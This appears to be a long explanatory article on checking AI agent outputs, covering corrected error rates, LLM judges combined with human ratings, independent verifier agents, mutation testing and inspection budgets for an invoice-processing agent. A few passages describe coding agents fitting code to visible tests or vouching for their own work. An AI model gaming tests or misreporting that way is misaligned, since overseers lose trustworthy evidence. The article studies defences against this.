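The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, corrects a measured error rate for the checkers' own mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges, and the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose clerks flag 8 of 300 records (2.67%), catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct records. The corrected error rate is (2.67% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) ≈ 2.1%.

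The office can estimate r and f by giving the clerks records whose correct contents it already knows, with errors planted in some of them. The planted errors should be of the same kinds as the agent's real ones. If they were all mistyped digits, the office would probably overestimate how well its clerks catch errors of interpretation.

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on f. In the example, it falls to 0.85% if f is really 2%, and becomes negative if f is 3%. Suppose the office had estimated f by giving clerks 200 correct records, of which they flagged two. The 95% interval for f would run from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which is too wide for the correction to be useful.

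*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates intervals that allow for chance in both the main sample and the sample used to estimate r, the share of errors a reviewer catches, and f, the share of correct records the reviewer wrongly flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of an error rate corrected for r and f grows as 1/(r − f)². A reviewer who catches half of the errors and flags a fifth of the correct records has an r − f of 0.3, which multiplies the variance by about 11. The paper also examines how the correction can make the worse of two systems look better when the same estimates of r and f are used for both.

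The office can avoid most of this trouble by having a second clerk re-check every flagged record against the invoice. That takes little time, because there are only eight, and it brings f close to zero. If the second clerk confirms five of the eight, the corrected rate is (5/300)/0.8, again about 2.1%.

### METR's study of maintainers

Reviewers' decisions are noisier when the standard is partly a matter of judgement, as it is for code. METR measured this noise in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 pull requests that AI had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which were which.

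The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. On average, they rated these changes 90% ready to merge, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with acceptances in place of flags. It assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark's automated test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

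A baseline from 47 changes is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. Replacing 68% with either end of that interval would make the gap about 16 or 29 points, which is large either way.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the automated tests don't measure. The tests were seldom too strict, though. When maintainers reviewed 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests, they found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

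The study covered three projects and one benchmark, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some of the human changes. The agents had one attempt at each problem and could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as human developers usually can. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may do much better. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the 68% is a reason to include known good work in any blind review.

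### Combining human and model ratings

With two-stage sampling, a language model can cheaply rate all 10,000 invoice records first, and clerks can then rate a random few hundred. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, keeps the human ratings as the standard and uses the model's ratings to make the estimate more precise. A common alternative is to check that the model agrees with people on a small sample and then rely on the model alone.

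One way to calculate the result is prediction-powered inference. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the office's estimate would be

ȳ + λ(ḡ_rest − ḡ_sample),

where ȳ is the share of the sample that clerks found wrong, ḡ_rest is the share of the unreviewed records that the model flagged, and ḡ_sample is the share of the sample that it flagged. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose clerks find errors in 3% of the sample, and the model flags 6% of the sample but only 4.7% of the other records. The sample probably contains more bad records than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 3%. With λ = 0.4 it is 3% − 0.4 × 1.3%, or about 2.5%.

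If the model flags too many records everywhere, the excess appears in both ḡ terms and cancels out on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the model is. But it estimates how the clerks would have judged all the records, so it leaves out any errors they would miss.

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones. If people alone would need n* ratings for a given precision, Kim's formula is

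1/n* ≈ (1/N)[1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − R²)],

where N is the number of outputs the model rates and π is the share of them that people also rate. With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, the model can rate 2,000 outputs and people only 65. Having the model rate more outputs helps very little after that, because the number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose the model catches 90% of the 200 wrong records and flags 3% of the correct ones. It flags 4.74% of all records, and

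R² = (0.018 − 0.02 × 0.0474)² / [(0.02 × 0.98)(0.0474 × 0.9526)] ≈ 0.33.

The clerks would still have to read about 200 records to match the precision of reading 300 without the model. Even that saving depends on choosing λ well, and the best value here is a little under 0.4. With λ = 1, the model's false alarms would add more noise than its correct flags remove, and the clerks would have to read more than 450 records for the same precision.

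Measured savings have been similar. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human ratings of search results with ratings from Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50. Matching that with human ratings alone would have taken about 49, so the model saved roughly 19. *The RAT* (2026) tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found that a model with many false alarms added little to 200 human ratings, even when it supplied many of its own. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that if the judge is only as accurate as the model it rates, combining its ratings with human ones can at best halve the human work.

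If the model predicts human ratings well for some kinds of output and poorly for others, stratified sampling can further reduce the number of human ratings needed, because people can concentrate on the kinds it predicts poorly. In Kim's calculations, the reduction was up to 12.9% when this difference was large, but barely 2% when it was moderate.

The office needs a pilot study to estimate R² before it can choose the sample size. If that estimate is too high, the clerks will read too few records to reach the precision the office wants. A new version of the invoice agent may also make errors that the judging model doesn't detect. R² would then fall and the interval would widen, but the office would see this only if its clerks kept reading fresh random samples.

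## Keeping the checks independent and testing the tests

The coding agent that wrote the office's bill-splitting function can also write its tests, run them and report that they all pass. That report is weak evidence that the function is correct, because the same agent decided what to build, what to test and what results to expect. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) point out that standards for critical software already require verification to be independent of development, and they propose a similar separation for coding agents.

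### Why an agent's own tests pass

An agent that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misreading into both. Suppose the office's rule says that the first department, meaning the first one listed on the bill, pays any leftover cent. If the agent takes "first" to mean first in the alphabet, it will use that order in both the function and the expected results, and every test will pass. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar mistake by human programmers, whose satellite catalogue published a wrong count because its supposedly separate checks failed in the same way. Tests written from faulty code can also treat the faulty behaviour as correct. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

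The tests may also omit cases the agent didn't think of. The function might split credit notes correctly today, but if no test includes one, a later change could break that behavior without anyone noticing.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions by having six AI models write tests for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the programs. The researchers then ran the tests on an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which broke one requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants, and four of the six caught fewer than 40%. Yet when Opus wrote programs from the same specifications, they passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so it could implement most of the requirements it failed to test.

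Many tests covered a program's main functions but missed combinations of inputs. One program had to search several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search on only one file, so it missed the fault. Combining the tests of three models raised the share of mutants caught from 54% to only 59%. These mutants were unusually hard to catch. For 73% of them, only one reference test detected the fault. The scores therefore don't measure how many everyday faults the models would miss.

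An agent can also keep revising a program until it passes the visible tests without making it correct, because many wrong programs would pass the same tests. A golden dataset loses value in the same way when a developer keeps tuning an agent on the dataset's visible cases.

### Writing the checks before seeing the code

Sion and April's procedure uses a second agent, the verifier, which starts in a fresh session. It receives the specification and the function's name, but not the code, the builder's tests or the builder's reasoning. The verifier writes its tests from the specification, and the office then freezes them so the verifier can't relax them after reading the code.

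Code can strongly influence the checks an agent writes. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a written requirement and a program for each of 291 tasks, and told them to treat the requirement as the standard. For each task, the researchers ran the agents' checks on one program that broke the requirement and at least two that met it. When the agents had seen a correct program, their checks judged all the programs correctly on 45% to 63% of the tasks. On 15% to 27% of the tasks, the checks rejected a correct program because they demanded something the requirement didn't.

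On a subset of 100 tasks, the researchers showed the agents the faulty program instead. The share of tasks with entirely correct verdicts fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the fault on 33% of these tasks, down from 66%. When one of its checks failed on the program it had seen, Opus usually attributed the failure to the check. GPT-5.6 Sol usually attributed it to the program and caught nearly as many faults as before, but its checks rejected the correct program on 29% of the tasks, up from 4%. The study shows that the program the agents saw affected their checks despite instructions to follow the requirement. It doesn't measure how well they would do from the requirement alone, because they always saw some program.

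This approach needs a detailed specification. On 30 of the *TestSuiteBench* programs, the tests Sol wrote from the researchers' specifications caught 25.5% of the mutants, while those it wrote from the developers' own documentation caught 4.0%. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined 200 tests that passed on the correct program but missed at least one mutant. Depending on the agent, 90% to 99% of them missed mutants where the requirement didn't fully state the starting conditions or the expected result.

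The verifier should also list anything the specification leaves unclear. In Sion and April's experiment, verifiers working from the specification raised at least one question in 91% of runs. For the bill-splitting function, a bookkeeper could settle what "first department" means before anyone tests the code.

The office then gives the builder a few example bills as visible tests and holds back the verifier's tests. When a held-back test fails, the builder receives the bill, the shares its function returned and the rule they broke. It doesn't receive the test itself, because it could then fit its code to that test. The builder can reject the reported failure if the rule contradicts the specification, since a false rule could lead it to change correct code. After each repair, the office reruns all the tests, because a change that fixes one bill may break another.

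Finally, the verifier reads the code and adds tests based on it. For example, if the function handles bills above €10,000 separately, the verifier tests bills around that amount, even if the specification gives no reason to. It can't change the tests it wrote earlier.

### Testing the tests with mutants

Mutation testing shows whether a set of tests would notice a fault. This version of the function is correct:

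```python
def split(total, n):
    share, left = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1 if i < left else share for i in range(n)]
```

The second line calculates the basic share and the number of cents left over. The third line charges one extra cent to that many departments, starting from the top of the list, which Python counts from 0. One mutant changes `i < left` to `i <= left`, so one department too many pays an extra cent. This mutant splits €100.00 among three departments as €33.34, €33.34 and €33.33, which add up to €100.01.

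Suppose the tests check only that the function returns n shares and that no two shares differ by more than one cent. The mutant passes on every bill, which testers call "surviving". Code coverage wouldn't reveal the gap, because the tests run every line of the function. If the office adds a check that the shares add up to the total, the mutant fails on the first bill.

The share of mutants that a set of tests catches is its mutation score:

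mutation score = mutants caught / (working mutants − duplicates − equivalent mutants).

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that duplicate and equivalent mutants don't expose weaknesses in the tests. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no valid test can catch it. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a model labelled its change as breaking a plotting library's handling of grid lines, but the change only left out a comment.

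A surviving mutant may also show that the specification is incomplete. For example, a mutant that charges the extra cent to the last department passes all three of the office's rules, because none of them specifies which department pays it.

Many tests run the right code but check too little of the result. *TestPrism* (2026) describes tests for a program that groups brackets. The tests included unmatched brackets but checked only the number of results, so a program that discarded valid groups passed.

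In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified. They made 32 kinds of small change to the correct repairs, such as replacing > with >= or skipping a loop, and had a language model write some variants. On 77% of the problems, at least one altered repair passed all the existing tests. Some of these changes may have been harmless, so 77% could overstate how many problems have weak tests.

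The researchers then generated tests aimed at the survivors. They kept a new test only if it passed on the correct repair, failed on at least one survivor, and still passed after they rewrote the repair without changing its behaviour. This produced 1,014 tests for 211 of the problems.

SWE-ABS compared tests aimed at surviving mutants with tests aimed at lines of code that no test had run. Its first set of new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for the unrun lines raised this to 198, and adding tests for the surviving mutants raised it to 251.

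### What a fresh verifier added

Sion and April tested their approach on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements. The researchers wrote the first service, and AI models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the other two. Each of the 46 planted faults was a small change to a correct program, and the changed program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

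In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built a program and wrote its own tests. Other agents then wrote separate sets of tests, and the researchers measured how many of the planted faults each set caught. They did this five times for each service, making 15 runs. All 15 finished programs were correct, and the last two columns of the table show how many of them the tests would have blocked if one failed test stopped a release.

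| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught | Extra tokens per run | Programs blocked | Blocked after a software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 | 13 | 6 |
| Fresh verifier, specification and code together | 93.7% | 76,000 | 11 | 6 |
| Fresh verifier, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 126,000 | 14 | 8 |
| The same two steps with another provider's model | 85.1% | 70,000 | 4 | 0 |

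The main comparison, planned in advance, was between the builder's tests and the two-step procedure with the same model. The two-step tests caught 11 faults more often, one less often and the other 34 equally often (p = 0.006). There was no gain on equipment loans, where both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The builder's tests and the two-step tests differed mostly on faults in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, the documents and payments service recognises a repeated payment request by a key that must be tied to the user. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a user who logged in again could pay twice. Another did the same with the markers that keep a user's place in a long list. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-step tests caught them 6 times out of 10.

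In the two-step procedure, tests written before the verifier saw the code caught more faults than tests written afterwards. Of 230 chances to catch a fault, only the earlier tests succeeded in 27, only the later tests in 7, and both in 186. But a verifier that saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults than one that never saw it. The builder's code was correct in every run, so the verifier couldn't learn a wrong rule from reading it, as a verifier could from the faulty programs in *SpecGuardBench*.

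Tests written by the other provider's model, GPT-5.5, caught no more faults than the builder's own tests. The experiment compared only one model from each provider, so this result may reflect how well GPT-5.5 writes tests. Using different models also doesn't guarantee independence, since models often make the same mistakes.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a fresh session from that of extra work. The verifiers used 67,000 to 126,000 more tokens per run, while the builder had no matching allowance to extend its tests. With those extra tokens, the builder might have closed part of the gap.

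The experiment also can't show how often independent tests would stop a wrong program, because the builder produced none. The builder's final programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so the experiment found no shared misreading and no sign that the builder had fitted its code to the visible tests. It measured only what the builder's tests had left out.

### When the test software is wrong

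The drop between the last two columns of the table came from a defect in the software that ran the tests. Some of the verifiers' tests needed a list of inputs, but the software called them without one, so they failed on every program, including the correct reference programs. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder worked out what was wrong, rejected the complaints and left its program unchanged.

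Once the researchers ran these tests properly, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong. Most of those required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords that contain characters the system can't encode. Even so, the two-step tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. A low rate of wrong tests can block many releases because each release has to pass every test. If 0.7% of tests are wrong, a set of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. The office should therefore have someone compare a disputed test with the specification before the builder changes any code.

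Faulty test software can let wrong programs through as well. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's test-log parser often misread test names when an entry ran over two lines. After repairing this and other defects, they found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing. The two controls for golden cases also suit new tests, which should pass a function known to be correct and fail one known to be faulty.

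### How a strict test rejects valid work

A test is too strict if it requires something the specification doesn't. One of the tests generated for SWE-ABS required an exact error message from an astronomy library, so it would have rejected a correct repair that worded the message differently. The revised test checked only for a few key words, including the names of the expected and actual columns. A test can also be too strict by requiring a particular method. The bill-splitting function could use division or hand out the leftover cents one at a time, and a test that required one method would reject a correct function that used the other.

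Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how often tests make this mistake. For 619 real software problems, they collected 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones, an average of about 45 and 89 per problem. Coding agents then wrote tests for each problem, and the researchers applied three criteria:

- The tests reproduce the issue, which means they fail on the original program and pass on the developers' repair.
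- They accept every correct patch.
- They reject every wrong patch.

The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex agent, reproduced the issue on 59.29% of the problems but met all three criteria on only 9.21%. On average, its tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

The 9.21% is low partly because tests had to judge all of a problem's 133 or so patches correctly. If they judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, independently, they would get every patch right on only about 7% of the problems. The researchers had also removed the problems on which agents consistently reproduced the issue, which left harder ones. The 50.20% isn't subject to the all-or-nothing rule, but it comes from the same harder problems and counts a test that fails to run as not accepting the patch.

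Some of the apparent mistakes are open to dispute, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. One of Sol's tests for the web server Caddy accepted a patch labelled wrong because the test ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected a patch labelled correct because it required an error when a certain setting was empty, which the official tests don't require. The problem description doesn't make clear whether the order matters or whether the empty setting should cause an error.

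SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests by hand and found them too strict for 53 of the 500 problems. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78%. Leaving out all 53 problems would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15% of the 11,041.

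Even a corrected test may depend on a debatable reading of the task. One task, from the web framework Django, was to change how a program passes a password to a database. The new tests rejected 25 patches that failed when the password was a number instead of text. The Django developers' fix converts numbers to text, but Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords.

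## Choosing and combining the methods within a budget

The accounts office can't afford every check on every output. Reviewing all 10,000 records at five minutes each would take 833 hours a month, or about five full-time clerks. Four questions help it decide what to do instead:

1. Does a known-correct answer exist, or can the office pay somebody to produce one? If so, build a golden dataset and run it whenever the agent changes.
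2. Can somebody write down a rule that every correct output obeys? If so, check the rule on every output, or write a property test if the output is code.
3. Does a second system do the same task? If so, compare the two, especially while one replaces the other.
4. What does one missed error cost? The answer determines how many outputs people should read, from a small random sample to all of them.

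The bill-splitting function mainly needs a property test, because three short rules completely determine the amounts. A report on whether a supplier will go bankrupt is much harder to check. There is no agreed answer to compare it with, a program can check little beyond its quotations and sums, and a second report may differ without either being wrong. If a large contract depends on the report, a person has to read all of it.

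| Method | Reference it needs | Set-up cost | Cost per output | Inputs covered | Typical missed error | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden dataset | Agreed answers | About 20 minutes of staff time per case | One run of the agent | The kinds of case in the set | A new supplier's layout | A correct record that differs from a wrong reference |
| Property test | A rule for the code | A few hours per function | Almost nothing | Thousands of generated inputs | A fault that the generator never triggers | A rule that nobody promised |
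| Invariant | A rule for the records or actions | A few hours per rule | Almost nothing | Every record | A consistent record for the wrong supplier | A supplier's own mistake in adding up |
| Differential testing | A second system | Low if the system exists | A second run, plus time to settle any difference | Every input that both systems process | A mistake that both systems make | Two acceptable answers |
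| Sampled human check | A reviewer's judgement | A written definition of an error | Five minutes | The sample, with an estimate for the rest | A rare error outside the sample | A reviewer's mistake or personal preference |

The times are invented, like the rest of the office's figures. Fees for AI models are often small compared with staff costs. Naziri and colleagues paid about $2.20 per feature for property tests, and Sion and April's fresh verifiers used at most 126,000 extra tokens per run. But a bookkeeper still has to approve each rule and settle each disputed test.

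### A monthly plan for the invoice agent

Suppose the agent gets 200 of the month's 10,000 records wrong, and 120 of those break an invariant. The office compares the agent with its old system, in which clerks typed each record in eight minutes and got 50 in 10,000 wrong.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | All 10,000 records | 10 hours to correct 120 records |
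| Golden cases | 200 cases, three runs each, at every change to the agent | About 1.5 hours to read 18 changed results |
| Comparison with the clerks | Every invoice during the first month | Up to 21 hours to settle at most 250 differences |
| Human checks | 300 random records | 25 hours |

After the first month, the plan takes about 37 hours in a month with one change to the agent. That is less than 5% of the time needed to review every record.

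The golden cases require 600 runs of the new version and 600 of the old one. These would cost $36 per change at 3 cents a run, as in Bhardwaj's small experiments, but $6,000 at $5 a run. If 9% of results differ between versions, as in the earlier example, the smallest fall that one run per case would reliably detect is about 6 percentage points. Three runs per case would reduce that to between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how much of the difference comes from chance variation between runs.

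The golden cases could therefore miss a fall of 2 points, or 200 more wrong records a month. The invariants would probably reveal it within days, because violations would double from 120 to 240 a month if the new errors break invariants as often as the old ones did. So the office should track the daily number of violations as well as correct each record.

Once the clerks have corrected the 120 records, 80 wrong ones remain, and a random sample of 300 will contain two or three of them. The sample is used to estimate how many errors the other checks miss. If the clerks found no errors in it, that would rule out error rates above about 1%, provided they hadn't overlooked any.

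A language model could make that estimate more precise for the same money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of the model's ratings people should repeat:

share = √[(cost of a model rating / cost of a human check) × E / (V − E)].

E is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the human one, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If E is close to V or larger, the model is too inaccurate to help. The model in the previous section, which caught 90% of errors and flagged 3% of correct records, fails this test when a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, because E is 0.031 and V is 0.020.

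The same model becomes useful if the office replaces its flags with the probability that a record is wrong, which is 38% for flagged records and 0.2% for the rest. E then falls to 0.013. If a rating costs one cent and a human check costs €2, people should check about a tenth of the records that the model rates. The €600 that would have paid for 300 human checks then pays for about 2,800 ratings and 286 human checks, which together give an estimate as precise as about 400 human checks alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult in practice to start without data on such probabilities.

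### When the agent misreads one supplier's tax line

Suppose a telephone company sends 40 invoices a month, each for €1,000 plus €190 tax, and the agent starts misreading the tax line. If it enters €19 instead of €190, the line items and tax no longer add up to the total, so an invariant flags the first invoice.

The error is harder to find if the agent enters the tax as another charge. The record then shows €1,190 of charges, no tax and a total of €1,190. The sum is correct and the supplier receives the right payment, but the office doesn't reclaim €7,600 of tax that month. Checking that the tax rate is valid wouldn't catch the error either, because some invoices are properly free of tax.

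The golden cases can reveal this error if a new version of the agent caused it. A random set of 200 invoices has about a 55% chance of including one from this supplier. If it does, the overall score would fall by only half a percentage point, but a case that used to pass every time would now fail all three runs, which is unlikely to be chance. If the supplier changed its layout instead, the golden cases would miss the error because they contain only the old layout.

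During the first month, the comparison would show a difference on all 40 invoices if the clerks entered the tax correctly. After that month, the office no longer has the clerks' records to compare. A second agent could produce records for the comparison instead, but it might misread the same line.

The random sample of 300 has a 70% chance of including at least one of the 40 invoices, but the clerk also has to notice the mistake. With the 82% detection rate that Beck and colleagues measured for wrong digits, the chance of finding the problem that month is about 63%. With the 31% detection rate they measured for errors that require applying a rule, the chance is also about 31%.

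Once someone finds one of these errors, a program can list every record from that supplier with no tax, and a clerk can correct them. Two bookkeepers then write reference records for a few of the invoices, and the office adds some of these to its visible golden cases and some to the held-out ones.

The office can also write a new invariant: if a supplier charged tax on its previous invoice, the next record must show tax or include a reason for its absence. Before using the rule, the office should run it on several months of past records and count how many correct ones it flags. The rule is worthwhile when it covers many suppliers. If the mistake comes from one unusual layout, a golden case may be all the office can add.

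Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes a larger version of this process at Datadog, a monitoring software company. Datadog's agent investigates faults in customers' systems, and customers' comments on the results become new test cases. At first, engineers assembled the reference answers by hand, which took too long. When the agent began drafting them for people to check, the time to validate each case fell by more than 95% in one week.

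Datadog compared the draft references with human judgements and has people review those with low confidence scores to keep the agent's own mistakes out, but a mistake with a high score could still get through. The company also had to discard many early cases because they included only the data that pointed to the fault. The rebuilt set, which also includes irrelevant data, had 35% fewer cases and a pass rate about 11% lower. Datadog now runs the full set every week. Recently, a new way of reasoning did well on a small subset but made the agent perform worse on the full set.

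### Why detection rates don't add up

Suppose two checks each catch 120 of the 200 wrong records, or 60%. The share that at least one of them catches is

60% + 60% − the share that both catch.

If both checks catch the same 120 records, the combined rate stays at 60%. If they overlap on only 40 records, the minimum possible, they catch all 200. If their misses are independent, the second check catches 60% of the 80 records that the first one missed. That adds 48, for a total of 168, or 84%.

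Different checks' misses are often not independent, because some errors are hard for every check to catch. In the small experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, three of the 16 faults got past both the property tests and the example tests. If the misses had been independent, only one or two would have.

Anthropic compares combined checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can stop an error that passes through a hole in another. This works only if the checks miss different errors. If one rule about totals misses a wrong supplier, a second will probably miss it too, but a rule that compares tax numbers may catch it. The office can measure this overlap by keeping a list of past errors and recording which checks catch each one. A new check is worth its cost if it catches errors that the existing checks missed.

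*Closing the verification loop* (Keles, Menon and colleagues) describes how Datadog's engineers chose checks this way when coding agents built a replacement for Redis, a widely used data store. The engineers first compared each of the replacement's responses with that of a much simpler program. This found basic mistakes but couldn't find faults that depend on timing, so they added simulations of disk and network failures. On a later project, such a simulation, which took about five seconds per run, found a fault that could lose data.

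The engineers also gave the new data store the same workload as a real Redis system. The new store gave correct results but used eight times as much memory, which the correctness tests hadn't shown. Keles and colleagues estimate that writing explicit, testable rules takes two to three times as much effort as writing the code, and recommend matching that effort to the harm a failure would cause. Their results come from a test environment, so they don't show how many faults would remain in everyday use.

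False alarms accumulate too. If two checks each wrongly flag 3% of the 9,800 correct records, together they flag between 294 and 588. Reviewing 588 false alarms at five minutes each would take 49 hours, almost twice as long as reviewing the whole random sample.

### What review costs in practice

In 2025, Uber described a system for processing supplier invoices that combined several of these methods. It used past invoices as reference answers, requiring exact matches for fields such as the invoice number and allowing approximate matches for descriptions. A program applied business rules to each new record, and a person then reviewed the record beside the original document. Average handling time fell by 70%, and costs were 25% to 30% lower than with manual processing.

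Overall accuracy was 90%, so Uber still needed human review. It planned to remove the review only for kinds of invoice where past accuracy was 100%. That rule also needs a minimum number of invoices, because after 40 correct invoices from one supplier, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

The software company Oracle reports that Careem, a delivery business, cut the time per invoice from three minutes to less than one, with people still reviewing each record. This freed 332 hours a month, which implies about 10,000 invoices a month. At one minute each, the accounts office could review all its records in 167 hours instead of 833. But the office's five-minute review includes checking the bank account and tax treatment, and a one-minute review might miss more errors.

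The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports on a tool that sorted more than 50,000 public comments about the water industry into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per comment, so the experts can't have read them all closely. Officials also reviewed responses from stakeholders in detail by hand.

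The government says the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it had two chances to match. A tool that independently matched each group 55% of the time would match at least one 80% of the time. The F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match and has a maximum of 1, gives a fairer comparison. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

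### When to check everything by hand

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for factories that buy parts from suppliers. As Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains it, a factory should inspect every part if

share of parts that are faulty > cost of inspecting one part / cost of accepting a faulty one,

and otherwise inspect none. After the clerks correct the flagged records, 0.8% of the office's records are still wrong. Checking them all would pay only if a missed error cost more than 5/0.008 = 625 minutes of work, or about €250 at €24 an hour. If clerks notice only 80% of errors, the figure rises to about €310.

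The office can apply the rule separately to each group of invoices. If one error in twenty loses the full invoice amount and the others cost little, an error on a €5,000 invoice costs €250 on average. Clerks should read every invoice above roughly €5,000. For a group of new suppliers with 12% of records wrong, reading every record is worthwhile if a missed error takes up more than 42 minutes of staff time.

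The office needs random samples to know that the error rate is 0.8% and to notice if it rises, although Deming considered sampling a waste of money and a sample of 300 does leave most of the errors in place. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists another assumption behind the rule, that a faulty part will always fail a test of the finished product. An accounts office, however, may discover a wrong bank account only after the money has gone, if at all.

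Financial auditors combine full checks and samples in a similar way. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US audit standard, allows them to examine every item when there are only a few large ones, or when a program can do the work. They may also pick out suspicious items to check, but can't use the results to estimate errors in the rest. The related *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious error.

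Reviewing everything is also hard to sustain. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports a 2026 survey of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, which sells finance software. The survey found that finance teams spent 26% of their week checking AI output. Only 5% of the officers said they would send the board an unreviewed AI-written financial report.

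According to Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026), the research firm IDC also warns of tired and inattentive reviewers, and expects staff to move from checking individual transactions to designing and monitoring the automated process. Lijo found that an AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts when told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, but in none when told the true rate. People may react differently, but the office should tell its clerks the measured error rate.

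### When not to delegate the task

If a person has to check every output, using an agent saves time only when checking is much quicker than doing the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study of professional tasks by OpenAI, calculate the expected time as

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its output, H the time a person needs to do the task, and w the probability that the output is acceptable. The agent saves time if w is greater than (M + R)/H.

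In their data, that threshold was about 28%. GPT-4o produced acceptable work 12.5% of the time, so using it took longer than working without it. GPT-5's rate was 39%, which made the work only 1.12 times as fast. Lijo calculates that even a model that was always right could have made it at most 3.6 times as fast, because people would still have to review everything. These models are now old, and the formula underestimates the time they save. It assumes that a person redoes any output judged worse than a professional's, though the most common verdict on those outputs from GPT-5 was that they were acceptable but weaker. But the formula also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

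For the accounts office, w is 98%, a review takes five minutes and typing a record takes eight. If the clerks can do other work while the agent runs, checking every record takes an average of 5.16 minutes per invoice, so the agent still saves about 470 hours a month. If typing also took five minutes, the office would save no time by delegating the task and checking every record.

With the cheaper monthly plan, the office saves about 1,300 hours compared with typing but leaves about 30 more errors in the ledger than the clerks would. Lijo divides the hours saved by the number of extra errors to find the break-even point, about 43 hours of work per error. If the average extra error does more damage than that, the office should check more records or go back to typing them.

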